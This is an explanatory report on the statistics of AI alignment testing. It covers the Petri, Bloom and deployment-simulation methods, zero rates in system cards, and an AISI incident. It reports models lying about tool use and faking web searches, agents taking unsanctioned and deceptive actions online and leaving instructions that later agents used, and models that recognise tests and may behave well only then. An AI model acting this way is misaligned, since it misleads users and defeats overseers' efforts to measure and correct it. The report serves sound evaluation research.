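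Pooling the scenarios gives more power. If one model misbehaves in 5% of its 555 transcripts, auditors have an 80% chance of detecting a difference when another model's rate is about 9%, assuming the transcripts are independent. If the intraclass correlation within scenarios is 0.3, the second model's rate must be about 12% for the same chance of detection, though comparing the models scenario by scenario could recover some of the lost power. But if only ten of the scenarios could elicit the behavior, each model has just 50 relevant transcripts. If one model never misbehaves in those 50, the other must do so at least six times for the difference to be significant.

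The choice of scenarios also affects the average. Suppose a model deceives its user in every run of ten of the original 111 scenarios and never deceives its user in the others. Its rate is 9.0%. If it also never deceives its user in the 70 scenarios that Anthropic added later, including them lowers the rate to 5.5% without any change in the model. Anthropic calls the frequency of relevant seed instructions "largely arbitrary".

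Comparisons can be biased too. Anthropic found that GPT-5, as a judge, rated three OpenAI models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Averaging over five judges reduces the effect of one judge's bias to a fifth but doesn't remove it. The choice of auditor can also affect the results, since an auditor can roll back a conversation and try another approach. With an earlier version of the auditor's instructions, o4-mini elicited much more misbehavior than the other auditors did.

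### Frequency and severity in Bloom

Petri covers many behaviors in little depth, whereas its companion tool, Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), studies one at a time. With Bloom, a researcher specifies a behavior, a model writes scenarios meant to elicit it, and another model plays the user and any tools. The conversation stops when the behavior appears or the turn limit is reached. A judge then scores from 1 to 10 how strongly the behavior was present.

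Bloom summarizes these scores in two ways. The elicitation rate is the share of conversations that score at least 7, and the average presence score is the mean over all conversations. Two models could both average 4, one because every conversation scored 4 and the other because a third scored 10 and the rest scored 1. Their elicitation rates would be zero and one third. If only severe cases do harm, the second model is more worrying, but the average alone would not distinguish it from the first.

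To compare 16 models, Gupta and colleagues ran three repetitions of 100 conversations for each model and behavior, and reported the standard deviation across the repetitions. At a true rate of 10%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about three percentage points. An estimate from only three repetitions is very rough, and the true standard deviation could plausibly be from half to six times the reported figure. If none of the 300 conversations showed the behavior, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be 1.0%, but only for the kind of scenarios Bloom generated.

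Gupta and colleagues don't know the true prevalence of these behaviors, so they checked Bloom on models they had instructed to behave oddly. Bloom separated nine of the ten from the original models. The exception was self-promotion, which the original model already showed about as often. The measured gap also depends heavily on which model plays the user. For a model that grows more and more excited, the gap from the original was about one point when GPT-5 played the user and about six points when the other models did. Gupta and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish Bloom's settings along with its results.

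### Replaying real conversations

In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT traffic and keep each conversation up to the sampled message. They replace the older model's reply with one from the new model and use a judge to label only the new reply. The share of new replies that show a behavior is the forecast rate for the new model.

The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, all from people who allow OpenAI to train on their data, and removed identifying information. They left out business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attachments, so the forecasts don't cover those uses.

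For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts for 20 behaviors before looking at the real rates. These are some of the results, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | GPT-5.4, simulated | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
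| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's median error across several releases was a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted almost exactly how much more often GPT-5.4 would misstate what its tools had done. However, it was wrong by a factor of 21 for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web.

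Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and real rates. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviors are always far more common than others. The 20 published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

The formal test gave a similar result. The researchers had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate than the old rates, but it was more accurate for only 11 of 20 behaviors and no better overall (p = 0.66). It was more accurate for eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, the old rates are by definition off by at least that factor for these behaviors, and a developer can't know in advance which behaviors will change this much.

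The simulation has a clearer advantage over provoked rates. Of the 13 disallowed-content rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, it predicted the direction of change correctly for 12, compared with seven for Challenging Prompts. It also estimated GPT-5.4's rates better for six of nine types of content (p = 0.047), but the researchers corrected an error in this comparison after seeing the outcomes and don't treat it as confirmatory.

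To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's conversations using GPT-5.4 itself. The model and the conversations were the same, so any gap between the replayed and real rates must come mainly from the simulated environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Collecting more replies would not have helped, because they would have come from the same flawed environment.

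Coding agents are harder to simulate because they act on files and networks that have since changed. The researchers therefore gave another model access to the original session and code, and had it invent the tools' responses. When a judge had to choose which of two sessions was real, it picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Outside auditors don't have this traffic. When forecasts used 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection instead, their average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These forecasts picked the better of two models 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison.

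### Where the simulation loses resolution

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At exactly that rate, a sample of 200,000 independent messages would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time.

Finding a behavior that nobody has defined takes more cases than counting a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated search would notice any new type of misalignment that appeared at least ten times. They calculated how common a type would have to be to reliably appear that often in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations. Allowing for up to ten new types, the minimum rate was 0.00286%, or about one in 35,000.

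The search found no new type of misbehavior, which supports the claim that none occurred above a certain rate in the sampled traffic. This claim assumes that the search would recognize a new type if it appeared. The evidence for that assumption is that the search would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but calculator hacking was fairly common. A subtle form of sabotage could appear 50 times without the search recognizing it.

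### Zeros in system cards

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, often give rates as percentages. The 0.0% for non-violent wrongdoing in the first table comes from GPT-5.4's system card. If the test used 1,000 challenging prompts, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 0.3%, and that bound would apply only to such prompts. In use, the behavior occurred 11.4 times per 100,000 responses.

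Williams and colleagues report how often GPT-5.2 mentions in its reasoning that someone is testing its alignment. The rate is 0.018% in real traffic and 0.000% on OpenAI-Proof QA, a set of questions that OpenAI uses in its system cards. But the zero comes from 360 answers, too few to justify three decimal places. The upper bound on the true rate is 0.83%, or 46 times the rate in real traffic.

### Ten runs out of 122

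The same problems are worse when the behavior is serious and the sample is small. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models' abilities, including how well they can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge in a simulated network. In ten of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet, including attempts at deception. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

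Something went wrong in 10 of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval of 4.0% to 14.6%. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give 15.6%, but that would count some runs more than once. Actions within one run follow from one another. For example, an agent that creates a false identity will probably go on to use it. AISI says the cases arose mainly from one agent's sustained line of activity.

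The ten runs aren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The prompt was also misconfigured in a number of runs, so agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve the task within its limits. The interval therefore understates the true uncertainty.

The 8.2% also mixes models with very different results:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Observed rate | 95% interval |
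|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 10.0–36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1–14.9% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |

If the runs were independent, Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.02 for the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But if three of the nine Mythos runs went wrong only because of what an earlier agent had done, excluding them would raise the p-value to 0.11. The five other models had about nine runs each on average, and a model with Mythos 5's observed rate would complete nine runs without incident 12% of the time. Their clean records are therefore weak evidence that any one of them is safer than Mythos 5.

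By the two-rate formula, a planned comparison with 80% power would need roughly these numbers of independent runs:

| Rates to tell apart | Runs per model for one pair | Runs per model to compare all seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 21% | 50 | 90 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 380 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 830 |

The last column corrects for the 21 possible pairs. Auditors would also have to keep the runs from affecting one another, for example by removing everything an agent leaves behind before the next run starts.

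None of these rates is an estimate of prevalence. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is under other conditions. But ten runs are ample evidence that the behavior is possible, and the behavior is serious enough that AISI changed how it runs its tests on that evidence.

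### When a model recognizes the test

These calculations all assume that the model behaves the same in tests as in real use. Suppose a model sabotages 0.5% of real tasks but recognizes 99% of tests and behaves well in those. Its rate in tests will be 0.005%. An audit of 3,000 runs would find no sabotage 86% of the time, and would then report an upper bound of 0.1%, a fifth of the rate in real use. Adding more runs would not correct this, because the estimate would approach 0.005% rather than 0.5%.

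Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test. It classified 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real use and 5.1% of those from deployment simulation. A model that can recognize a test when asked may not consider the possibility otherwise, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 27% of runs designed to reveal scheming.

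It is harder to establish whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. AISI calls such changes in behavior a key problem for alignment tests, and it built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent on top of Petri. When Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, the rate at which Claude models said they were in a test fell by a median of 47%, but most models' rates of misbehavior stayed broadly similar. Some models took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but Anthropic thinks this was probably because the opportunities were easier to miss in the more realistic scenarios.

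Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how easily audit transcripts pass for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on coding tasks did not change significantly. Recognizing an audit may have little effect on this kind of cheating. However, the rates could still differ, and the audits were still distinguishable from real use even at 32.8%. According to Anthropic, Petri 3.0, which Mitchell dates to May 2026, added an option called Dish that lets auditors test a model with its real system prompt and surrounding software.

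Recognizing a staged scenario can also make a model look less safe. In one set of Petri scenarios, Anthropic had models discover that their company was secretly doing something harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Some still tried to report it to outsiders, which suggests that they were playing along with what looked like a story about wrongdoing. A model that does this would try to report more often in staged scenarios than in similar real situations.
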